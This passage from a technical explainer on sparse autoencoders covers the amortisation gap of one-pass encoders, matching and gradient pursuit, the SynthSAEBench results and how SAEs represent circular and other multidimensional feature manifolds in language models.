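Finding this code is called sparse inference. The hard part is choosing which latents to activate. There are about $10^{171}$ ways to pick 60 latents out of 16,384, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical methods approximate the solution by proposing a code, computing the residual (the part of the activation the code leaves unexplained), and using it to correct the code. An SAE encoder applies one linear map and one nonlinearity, without computing the residual. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes this as replacing a separate optimisation for every activation with a forward pass that may return a worse code. The amortisation gap measures how much worse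 the encoder's code is than the optimised one.

### Why a single pass cannot always be exact

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) prove that this gap cannot be zero, even in cases that a better algorithm could solve. They assume $N$ features in $M < N$ dimensions, with at most $K \ge 2$ active at once and any combination of that size possible. They also assume that the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning the map from sparse codes to activations nearly preserves distances, and that $M$ is at least $K \log(N/K)$, the number of dimensions at which compressed sensing can recover the code.

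The proof compares inputs that differ by one feature. Let $e_j$ be the encoder's row for latent $j$, so that the latent's reading is $e_j \cdot x$. When feature $j$ is active alone with strength $w$, the reading has to be $w$. If feature $i$ is then added with strength $v$, the reading becomes

$$w + v\,(e_j \cdot y_i) ,$$

and it still has to be $w$, so $e_j \cdot y_i = 0$. Any two features can be active together, so this holds for every pair. The $N \times N$ matrix of all the products $e_j \cdot y_i$ must then have nonzero entries on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which gives it rank $N$. But it is also the product of an $N \times M$ matrix and an $M \times N$ matrix, so its rank is at most $M$. Since $M < N$, no such encoder exists.

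O'Neill and colleagues write the proof for ReLU encoders. The same argument covers TopK and JumpReLU, because both pass the values of active latents through unchanged. A bias doesn't help, since it cancels when we compare the two inputs.

The theorem doesn't quantify the gap. O'Neill and colleagues explain in an appendix that it is a worst-case statement about recovering every possible code exactly. They discuss earlier work showing that a one-pass encoder can find the active latents with high probability when codes are random and its weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem is also about codes rather than reconstructions, so it doesn't always imply a residual. Two different codes with at most $K$ active latents cannot produce the same activation in this setting, but a wrong code with more active latents might reconstruct the activation perfectly.

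### Comparing encoders on known features

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active at a time. They compared four ways of computing the code:

- an ordinary SAE encoder;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one hidden layer between the activation and the code;
- sparse coding, which learns a dictionary but finds each code by repeated gradient steps on the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty;
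- inference-time optimisation, which keeps a trained SAE's dictionary and optimises only the code.

Each method's score was the correlation between its codes and the true coefficients. Given the true dictionary, the MLP scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder, and inference-time optimisation scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10 percent above the other three. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the MLP's lead over the SAE grew slightly.

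Sparse coding's advantage in reconstruction was much smaller, with only slightly less error than the SAE at the same L0. Its advantage on the codes may also be partly an artefact. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so about half of them were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot be negative. Sparse coding, as described in the paper, has no such restriction. This doesn't affect the comparison between the SAE and the MLP if both end in a ReLU. Crosstalk is also unusually strong in such a small space. With three of 16 features active in eight dimensions, it is typically half as large as the signal.

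O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE, an MLP and sparse coding on real activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 latents. The SAE reached a normalised squared error of 0.061 with 36 latents active on average, and the MLP reached 0.055 with 31, so the better encoder removed about a tenth of the error. The MLP's latents also scored higher on an automated interpretability test, with a median of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding had a larger error of 0.070, but the result isn't comparable because it used only about 19 latents above a tiny threshold. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised their sparse coding for this scale.

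### Matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

Most tests of the amortisation gap in language models use a greedy algorithm from the pursuit family. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes several of them. The simplest is matching pursuit:

1. Set the residual $r$ to the activation $x$ and all latents to zero.
2. Take the dot product of $r$ with every dictionary direction and pick the latent with the largest one.
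3. Give this latent the dot product as its value, and subtract its contribution from $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ latents are active.

Subtracting a strong feature also removes the crosstalk that it caused in all the other readings, so the later choices are more reliable than those of a one-pass encoder. But matching pursuit never revises a value it has already set. Because the directions overlap, subtracting a later latent can leave part of the residual along an earlier one. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the chosen latents with least squares after every step, which is slow on the hardware that runs language models. Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with one gradient step:

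1. Compute the residual $r = x - Dz$ for the current code $z$.
2. Compute the dot products $D^\top r$, and add the latent with the largest one to the active set.
3. Let $g$ be the vector of these dot products, with every entry outside the active set replaced by zero. Among changes to the active latents, this is the direction in which the error falls fastest.
4. Let $c = Dg$ and replace $z$ by $z + \alpha g$, where $\alpha = (c \cdot r)/(c \cdot c)$ is the step size that lowers the error most.
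5. Set any negative values to zero, and repeat from step 1 until there have been $k$ rounds.

With the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit also beat refitting the values of the latents the SAE encoder chose, so it seems to choose better latents as well as better values.

However, comparisons at equal L0 somewhat favour pursuit. Google DeepMind notes that SAE codes often contain many small values that hardly improve the reconstruction but still count towards L0. The team found that a dictionary trained with about 100 active latents gave better results with 20 active than an SAE trained with 20. It reached a similar conclusion when it simply kept the encoder's largest values, so part of the improvement came from the dictionary rather than the search.

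### Pursuit on a frozen dictionary

Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on the layer-20 Gemma 2 9B SAEs with L0 closest to 60. They froze each decoder and let pursuit use the same number of latents for each token as the SAE's encoder had used. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, while nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same.

They don't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a change in percentage points. If the FVU were 0.25 to begin with, a relative reduction would lower it to about 0.24, and a change in percentage points would lower it to between 0.20 and 0.22. Most of the error remains in both cases.

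Crosstalk in the coefficients alone could explain a reduction of roughly this size. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions. If 60 equally strong features are active and an encoder selects the right latents but uses uncorrected dot products as their values, the error is about $59/3584$, or 1.6 percent, of the activation's squared length. That would be about 7 percent of a total FVU of 0.25.

Selecting the wrong latents would usually cause more error. If the encoder often did so while the dictionary contained the right ones, pursuit should have reduced the error much more than it did. The result is therefore good evidence that the encoder isn't the main source of the error with these dictionaries.

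The flat nonlinear FVU is weaker evidence about which kind of error pursuit removed. Engels and colleagues guess that pursuit fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage. But crosstalk can also appear as linear error, so pursuit may have corrected a good deal of it without changing the nonlinear FVU.

The measured reduction is also only a lower limit on the amortisation gap, because greedy pursuit may miss the best code. The classical guarantee that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right $k$ latents requires every pair of directions to overlap by less than $1/(2k-1)$. For 60 active latents this limit is 0.008, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically overlap by 0.017. Pursuit often works well without this worst-case guarantee, but nobody has shown how close it comes to the best code on Gemma's activations.

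### Training with a stronger encoder

Freezing the decoder doesn't account for how the weak encoder affected the dictionary during training. The decoder learned directions that a single linear map could read. Features that overlap too much for such a map may never have received latents of their own, in which case a better algorithm at test time has no latents to activate for them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a related problem, that shallow encoders implicitly assume nearly orthogonal features. Its alternative is the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which uses matching pursuit as the encoder during training as well as at test time, so the dictionary adapts to it.

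*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compares MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE's training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, so the first few thousand latents also have to reconstruct the activation on their own. All the SAEs had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the same 300 million tokens. The MP-SAEs explained the most variance at both sparsity levels tested, with L0 near 85 and near 265. This gives some support to the objection that a weak encoder makes training worse, at least for reconstruction.

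But when Chanin trained classifiers on more than 140 datasets using only one or 16 latents at a time, those based on MP-SAEs did notably worse. The MP-SAEs also showed more feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to fire because a more specific latent already includes the general feature's direction. Chanin suspects that the MP-SAEs improved reconstruction without learning the model's features better, although he describes his comparison as less than rigorous.

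A better search doesn't make up for a crude dictionary either. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from a model's activations by repeatedly adding the ones that matching pursuit approximates worst using the current dictionary. These dictionaries reconstruct activations as well as SAEs do on some models, but they generally do worse.

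### SynthSAEBench

With a language model, nobody can check whether a lower error comes from better features. SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark used in the earlier worked example, was built to make this check possible. Its 16,384 features have base firing rates between 0.05 and 40 percent of inputs. To make the data more like language, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 features in 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. They also added weak random correlations between features.

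Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They measured explained variance and used two metrics for how well the latents matched the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is, despite its name, the average absolute cosine similarity between matched latents and features. The F1 score measures how well a latent's firing predicts when its feature is present, where 1 is perfect.

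| SAE design | Explained variance | Match with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | highest | poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | intermediate | intermediate |
| Matryoshka (BatchTopK) | poor | best, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | poor | poor |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal on both counts. The L1 SAE's ranking comes from a version of the benchmark with deeper trees, in which the other designs showed the same general pattern. The L1 SAE did have the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely, but every design's F1 score and explained variance fell under that condition because a weakly active feature is hard to distinguish from crosstalk.

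The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail in these ways even when every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training. That conclusion is too strong for language models, because their activations may also contain nonlinear features that cause further errors.

The benchmark also provides evidence that one-pass encoders could detect features better than they do in trained SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features and reached an average F1 of 0.974. A probe applies a threshold to a linear read-out, and a JumpReLU encoder determines whether a latent fires in the same way. A one-pass encoder could therefore detect these features almost perfectly despite the crosstalk, so the best SAE's much lower score must come largely from what the encoder and dictionary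 learn in training. The probes only detect whether a feature is present, so they don't show that one pass could also estimate its strength accurately.

A limited amount of extra inference may still help. In *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude searched for changes that would raise the benchmark scores. One change it found adds a single correction step to the encoder. The SAE computes the residual of its first code, encodes this residual with the same matrix, and adds 0.3 times the result to the code. The correction step and several changes to training together raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. With more than three correction steps, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well.

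Chanin also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true coefficients, and its MCC was only about 0.87, so even a perfect encoder would not make the directions fully correct at this width. He warns that the search may have overfit to this one benchmark, and his results on language models are mixed so far.

### Fitting superposition noise

In the earlier experiment with 256 to 1,536 dimensions, the MP-SAE was the only design that explained more variance when the features overlapped more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting superposition noise. Scaled from the benchmark's standard setting, a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour would be about 0.26 at 256 dimensions and 0.11 at 1,536.

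For a small example of such overfitting, let three features have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and let only the first two be active, each with strength one, so that $x = (1, 1)$. Suppose the encoder may activate only one latent. Activating either of the correct latents leaves half of the squared length of $x$ unexplained. Activating the third latent with a value of 1.4 leaves only 2 percent unexplained, although its feature is absent. This is the best code under the sparsity limit, so exact optimisation would choose the wrong feature too.

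The overlaps in this example are much larger than typical ones, but a long dictionary offers many chances to find a useful one. If a leftover vector points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, its squared cosine similarity with the best match among 4,096 random dictionary directions is about $13/d$. In 256 dimensions, a single step of matching pursuit would remove about 5 percent of the leftover's squared length, whatever the leftover consists of. In 768 dimensions it would remove 1.7 percent, and in 1,536 dimensions less than 1 percent. In the experiment, the SAE took 25 such steps on every input, and there was plenty left to fit because three quarters of the features had no latent of their own.

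An ordinary encoder computes every latent directly from the original activation, so it has much less opportunity to activate a latent just because it fits what the other latents leave unexplained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may be why simple encoders are so hard to outperform in practice.

Lower error with a stronger encoder therefore doesn't prove that the original encoder missed the right latents. Some of the 3 to 5 percent that pursuit removed on Gemma 2 9B may come from the same kind of fitting, although chance overlaps are smaller in 3,584 dimensions.

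### How much of this is interference error

The part of the amortisation gap that comes from overlap between features counts as interference error under the working definition, even though the flaw is in the SAE. But latents can overlap even if every feature has its own orthogonal direction. A wide SAE may split one feature among several latents with similar directions, and an SAE with too low an L0 learns mixtures of features that share components. A one-pass encoder would confuse these latents too. The resulting error isn't interference error, and nobody has measured how large it is compared with the rest of the encoder's error.

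## Features that are not single directions

The calculations so far have given each feature a single direction. A feature can also take values in several dimensions, and the sum $x = \sum_i w_i\,y_i$ then becomes

$$x = \sum_i S_i\, f_i ,$$

where the $d_i$ columns of the matrix $S_i$ span a small subspace and $f_i$ is a vector of $d_i$ numbers that is zero on most inputs. An ordinary feature has $d_i = 1$. If the possible values of $f_i$ form a curve or a surface, such as a circle, the feature is a feature manifold.

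Multidimensional and nonlinear features affect reconstruction differently, though they are often confused. A multidimensional feature is added to the activation and stays in a fixed subspace, so an SAE can reconstruct it exactly if enough latents in that subspace are active. A nonlinear feature has no subspace of its own, so no linear projection isolates it. For example, its value may depend on the size of a component instead of its direction.

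### Circles in language models

The best-known multidimensional features are circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, which Engels, Michaud and others described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They counted a feature as multidimensional only if it could not be split into smaller features that are independent of each other or never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the shape of the result. Some groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B produced circles of days or months.

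A model might contain such a circle without using it. To test this, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "two days from Monday" and moved the activation to another day's position on the circle. The answers tended to shift accordingly, which suggests the models use the circle in the calculation.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report similar shapes for other concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one variable, such as the temperature outside or a person's age, and plotted the last token's activation along the few directions in which it varied most. Ages and temperatures lay along lines, days on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a curved bowl. They then moved the activation in small steps from one value's average position to the next. For temperature, the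 probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly.

These experiments show that curved features exist and influence the output. They don't show how much of an activation such features make up in ordinary text, because the test sentences held nearly everything else constant.

### Codes that use magnitude

The standard example of a nonlinear feature comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat their input. The smallest networks marked each token's position by an order of magnitude instead of a direction. The stored tokens form layers of decreasing size, so this is called an onion code. To test this description, the researchers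 learned a scaling factor for each position and used it to read and replace individual tokens. Larger networks had linear representations.

A simplified onion code shows what an SAE would do with one. Suppose that the network stores tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, in that order, as

$$x = y_a + 0.1\,y_b + 0.01\,y_c .$$

The variable "which token came second" has no direction here, because $y_b$ would also represent $b$ in first or third place. Yet an SAE with a latent for each token's direction reconstructs $x$ exactly, with the values 1, 0.1 and 0.01, although its latents would be hard to interpret. If a threshold removed the two smaller values, the code would lose two of the three tokens, but for orthogonal directions the error would rise to only 1 percent of the squared length. An onion code can therefore leave a lot of information in the residual while keeping it small, so it's a poor explanation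 for large reconstruction error.

The result for recurrent networks doesn't establish that language models use onion codes. A transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because its attention layers can read the activations of earlier tokens. The rescaling that transformers apply to the activation before each step wouldn't prevent an onion code, because it leaves the ratios between components unchanged.

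### The error on a circle

Suppose that a feature's values are uniformly distributed on a circle of radius one around the origin, and that an SAE has $n$ evenly spaced latent directions in the same plane. If only one latent can be active, the best choice is the nearest one. It lies at an angle $\varphi$ of at most $\pi/n$ from the activation, its best value is $\cos\varphi$, and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The average error is

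$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi\; d\varphi \;=\; \frac12 - \frac{n\,\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi} .$$

Because the feature has a variance of one, its mean squared reconstruction error equals its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The FVU is 18 percent with four latents, 5 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with 24.

With two active latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Four latents along the positive and negative axes are enough, since any point on the circle is a nonnegative combination of two neighbouring axis directions. Three latents 120 degrees apart would also be enough. The error therefore comes from a sparsity limit that allows the feature fewer active latents than it has dimensions, not from curvature itself.

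Even with only one latent active at a time, the error is zero if the feature takes only a few distinct values. For example, seven latents can represent the seven days of the week exactly. The formula matters only to the extent that the model also represents values in between, such as late on a Sunday night.

Features with more dimensions are harder to approximate. For a sphere in eight dimensions and 1,000 latents with random directions, a single active latent leaves an average error of about 21 percent. A second latent, chosen to match the remaining error, reduces it to about 4 percent. So even in eight dimensions, a large error requires a very tight limit on the number of active latents.

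An L1 penalty rewards using fewer active latents for each point, although it doesn't limit their number. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs on a circle of fixed radius. Each latent fired on one arc, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 and 24. Michaud et al. describe this as tiling the manifold. The total loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents.

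Tiling lowers the loss mainly by lowering the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, four axis latents at their best values have an average loss of about 0.122, of which only 0.005 is squared error. With unlimited tiles and one active latent, the loss is 0.0975 and the squared error is 0.0025. The loss therefore falls by a fifth, although the reconstruction was already nearly perfect. This matters for the scaling results below because Michaud and colleagues measure the total loss, not the reconstruction error.

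### How an SAE divides its latents

Every latent that tiles a common manifold is one that the SAE could have used for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues treat the choice as an allocation problem, adapting a model that Brill had proposed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the expected loss of an SAE with $N$ latents is

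$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

They use the power law for frequencies introduced earlier, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and assume that the loss on each feature also falls as a power, $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent has to be worth the same for every feature, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} .$$

What happens as the SAE grows depends on which exponent is larger.

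- **If $\alpha < \beta$**, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Manifolds take up some latents, but they don't stop the SAE from finding new features.
- **If $\beta < \alpha$**, a few common manifolds take a fixed share of all latents, however many there are. The number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$.

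A single manifold can cause the second outcome. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and the rest are ordinary, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

We can reproduce this figure approximately. The SAE gives latents to the manifold until one more would gain no more there than on the most common feature not yet found. If it has found $D$ features, that point is where

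$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $n$ close to 100 million, $D$ is 3.4 million.

This SAE misses many features but little of the variance. If the features are equally strong, those beyond the 3 million most common contribute only 0.04 percent of the total variance. This is expected because an optimal SAE tiles a manifold only when doing so lowers its loss more than learning new features would. In this model, manifolds explain missing features much better than they explain missing variance.

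### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues say they cannot tell whether real SAEs are in the bad regime, because both exponents are unknown. To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on spheres of fixed radius. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ between 100 and 10,000 latents. This power law can't continue indefinitely, because at least one latent has to be active, and its activation adds a penalty to the loss. For a sphere in eight dimensions with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss starts at about 0.213 with 16 axis latents and cannot fall below 0.0975.

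To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency. The frequencies fell with rank at slopes of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$, from which they infer an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. Over this range of ranks, the SAEs would then be in the harmless regime for any positive $\beta$. Neither reading is reliable, because tiling and feature splitting change how often latents fire. A more speculative estimate equates $\alpha$ with the exponents of published scaling laws for language models, which range from 0.07 to 0.34 and would exceed the $\beta$ of 0.05 for spheres.

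They also looked for tiling directly. Latents that tile a small manifold closely should have nearly parallel decoder directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions, but very few pairs were nearly parallel. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one SAE they examined further, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, and many of the live ones fired on single digits or letters. Perhaps the SAE had begun to tile something there before some of the latents died.

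This is evidence against fine tiling but not against coarse tiling. Neighbouring latents on a circle reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 latents. With eight latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and the reconstruction error is 5 percent when one latent is active.

### When a feature also varies in strength

Michaud and colleagues' strongest argument against runaway tiling comes from manifolds with varying radius. When vector lengths ranged from 0.5 to 2, both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in a language model can vary in strength, and the earlier study of circles for days and months found such variation.

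The plateau may owe as much to the encoder as to the shape of the data. Multiplying a point by two doesn't change which latents reconstruct it best, so an SAE that could compute the best code for each input would benefit from tiling at every radius. A ReLU encoder can't do this. A latent with encoder row $w$ fires when $w \cdot x$ exceeds some threshold $b$, or, for a point at radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$ from $w$, when

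$$r\cos\varphi > \frac{b}{\lVert w\rVert} .$$

On a circle of fixed radius, a high enough threshold makes the latent fire only on a narrow arc. But if the same latent must also fire at a radius of 0.5, $b/\lVert w\rVert$ must be below 0.5. At a radius of 2, the latent then fires whenever $\cos\varphi$ exceeds 0.25, so it is active on at least 151 degrees of the circle. Narrow tiles are therefore impossible, and the axis solution is a natural alternative. A JumpReLU has the same limitation because its thresholds are also fixed.

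This argument doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues did not test on these manifolds. A TopK encoder compares the latents' readings, and without biases their order stays the same when the activation doubles, so the encoder can tile a manifold of any radius. But it has trouble activating only one tile. With 24 latents on a circle, when one latent is perfectly aligned with the activation, its two neighbours' readings are 97 percent as high. The encoder may well select both neighbours before a weaker latent for some other feature, although they add almost nothing to the reconstruction.

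### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues examine which latents are active at different points on a manifold to study how SAEs represent it. Let $q$ be the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold, so $q = 2$ for a circle. They distinguish three regimes.

- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most $q$ latents reconstructs every point on the manifold.
- **Shattering:** each latent responds to its own region, and different regions have almost no active latents in common.
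- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping regions are active together, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. All three regimes can have a low reconstruction error, so the error alone doesn't show which one an SAE is in.

They prove a condition under which capture occurs. Suppose that some $q$ latents span the manifold's subspace and that no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than $\mu$, where

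$$\mu < \frac{1}{2q-1} .$$

If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold with a small error, orthogonal matching pursuit on its dictionary captures the manifold with an error of similar size. The limit on $\mu$ is one third for a circle and one seventh for a manifold in four dimensions. This limit has the same form as the one in the earlier guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit, with $q$ in place of the total number of active latents.

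In practice, the condition excludes most of the interesting cases because it applies to every pair of latents in the dictionary. An SAE that has started to tile a circle with eight latents already violates it. The theorem also assumes low error, so it describes how an SAE represents a manifold it reconstructs well and doesn't explain why it would reconstruct one badly. The limit of $q$ latents is also too strict for some manifolds. Latents can't be negative, so two of them can't cover a circle around the origin, and an SAE that uses three or four isn't using more than it needs.

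Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on artificial data. They defined 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active on each input. For each manifold, they selected a few decoder directions and measured how much of the manifold's variance the corresponding latents explained, using the SAE's own values for them.

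The best limit on active latents seems to depend on the measure used. Small groups of latents worked best when the SAE had about four active latents. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer were active, and redundant latents fired together when many more were. However, the latents separated most cleanly into one group per manifold at about 8 to 16 active latents. Four manifolds of these kinds occupy between 10 and 11 dimensions on average, so an SAE with four active latents cannot have reconstructed all of them through full capture.

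Bhalla and colleagues next trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. As they added latents to the group for a manifold, the variance explained kept rising well past the manifold's dimension before it levelled off. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

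Individual latents responded to only part of a manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, many SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. Such groups resemble neurons in an animal's brain that each respond to one range of a variable, such as the animal's location. Different SAE designs learned quite different latents overall, but their codes agreed much better when Bhalla and colleagues compared them only on points from one manifold.

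Features that are not single directions may explain part of the disagreement between training runs. On a circle with varying radius, four latents along the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes give zero error however the axes are rotated, so the reconstruction loss does not favour any rotation. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found stable regions covered by unstable latents. Such manifolds would produce this pattern, but so could ordinary features that an SAE mixes in different ways.

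Fragmented features can also arise without curvature. Mencattini and colleagues attribute the fragmentation of visual concepts to the SAE's training objective, which has no term for the relation between neighbouring image patches. When they added one, the SAEs recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data. On a real vision model, SAEs trained with the added term reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately, mostly in fine spatial detail.

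### Manifolds made of ordinary features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that every activation is a sparse sum of one-dimensional features, which they call atoms. On this view, manifolds appear because certain atoms tend to be active together. Because a circle in a plot could arise this way, it doesn't prove that the model has a circular feature. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, an SAE with the right number of active latents recovers the most common atoms first, and more of them as its dictionary grows.

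Peng and colleagues' evidence comes from text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. They embedded the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" with one of Google's models and picked out twelve latents related to months in an SAE with 131,072 latents. They then plotted only the twelve latents' values along their main directions of variation, ignoring the decoder directions. The geometric structure of the dates appeared in this plot too. They found the same for eight latents and 374 colours. Since these plots did not use the decoder directions, the structure must come from which latents are active together, and how strongly. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours by inspection, so the examples show that ordinary features can produce manifolds, but not how often they do.

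In a small model, each month has its own orthogonal direction. As the date moves from the middle of one month to the middle of the next, the first month's latent falls linearly from 1 to 0 while the second's rises from 0 to 1. In the plane of greatest variance, the activations then trace a twelve-sided polygon that looks much like a circle. But this plane contains only 27 percent of the variance, and the rest is spread over nine other dimensions. A circular feature in a single plane would have all of its variance there. Two-dimensional plots of the two cases would look nearly the same, but one could tell them apart by measuring the share of variance that the plot contains.

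Bhalla and colleagues report that their manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B can be described well by a small number of directions. This suggests that the features are low-dimensional, at least in that model and for the concepts studied.

The two views directly conflict in only some cases. Peng and colleagues assume that any small set of atom directions is linearly independent. Reconstructing a circle centred on the origin with nonnegative values takes at least three directions in the same plane, which are always linearly dependent, which breaks this assumption. But real activations for the days of the week probably also share a component that shifts the circle away from the origin. Three independent directions around the circle can then reconstruct every point exactly. An SAE with these three latents would capture the manifold in Bhalla and colleagues' sense, apart from the shared component's extra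 dimension, and its latents would also be atoms that always fire together.

Peng and colleagues offer further evidence for atoms, but most of it doesn't rule out manifolds. About 70 percent of the latent directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. On a circle, four evenly spaced latents are enough to give any direction such a counterpart, so tiles could also pass this test. Their comparison of when latents fire is more informative, because finer tiles should respond to narrower ranges. In that comparison, 60 percent of latents persisted for one model and 66 percent for the other, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Most latents in these SAEs are apparently not tiles that get finer as the SAE grows.

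In one experiment, a latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared as the SAE grew and returned in the largest SAEs. The latent did not disappear when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. Feature splitting may thus result mainly from too few active latents, as tiling on a circle does.

### How much error manifolds could explain

None of this work measures what share of an SAE's error comes from manifolds, but the circle example puts rough limits on it. A manifold's contribution to the total FVU is its share of the activation's variance times the fraction of that variance the SAE fails to reconstruct. If every feature in a model were a circle with eight latents, one of them active at a time, the total FVU would be 5 percent. With only four latents per circle, manifolds carrying 28 percent of the variance could produce the same FVU. But an SAE gains most from adding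 latents, or activating a second one, for features with that much variance, so coarse tiling of important manifolds is unlikely to last.

If manifolds cause error because too few latents can be active, raising the limit on active latents should remove much of that error. The figures below provide another check, using SAEs with 32,768 latents that Bhalla and colleagues trained.

| SAE design | FVU with 64 active latents | FVU with 256 active latents |
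|---|---|---|
| TopK | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| BatchTopK | 14.2% | 11.7% |
| Matryoshka | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| JumpReLU | 15.9% | 13.3% |

Allowing four times as many active latents reduced the reconstruction error by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points. Some of that reduction may come from activating more ordinary features, in which case manifolds account for less of it. The manifold contribution could also be larger than the reduction, because the encoder may have used the additional latents on redundant neighbours and the SAEs may not have been trained enough. Doubling the number of latents in the TopK SAE with 128 active latents raised its FVU from 13.9 to 15.2 percent, which shouldn't happen with sufficient training. The comparison therefore suggests that manifolds contribute modestly to the error, but it doesn't set a firm upper limit.

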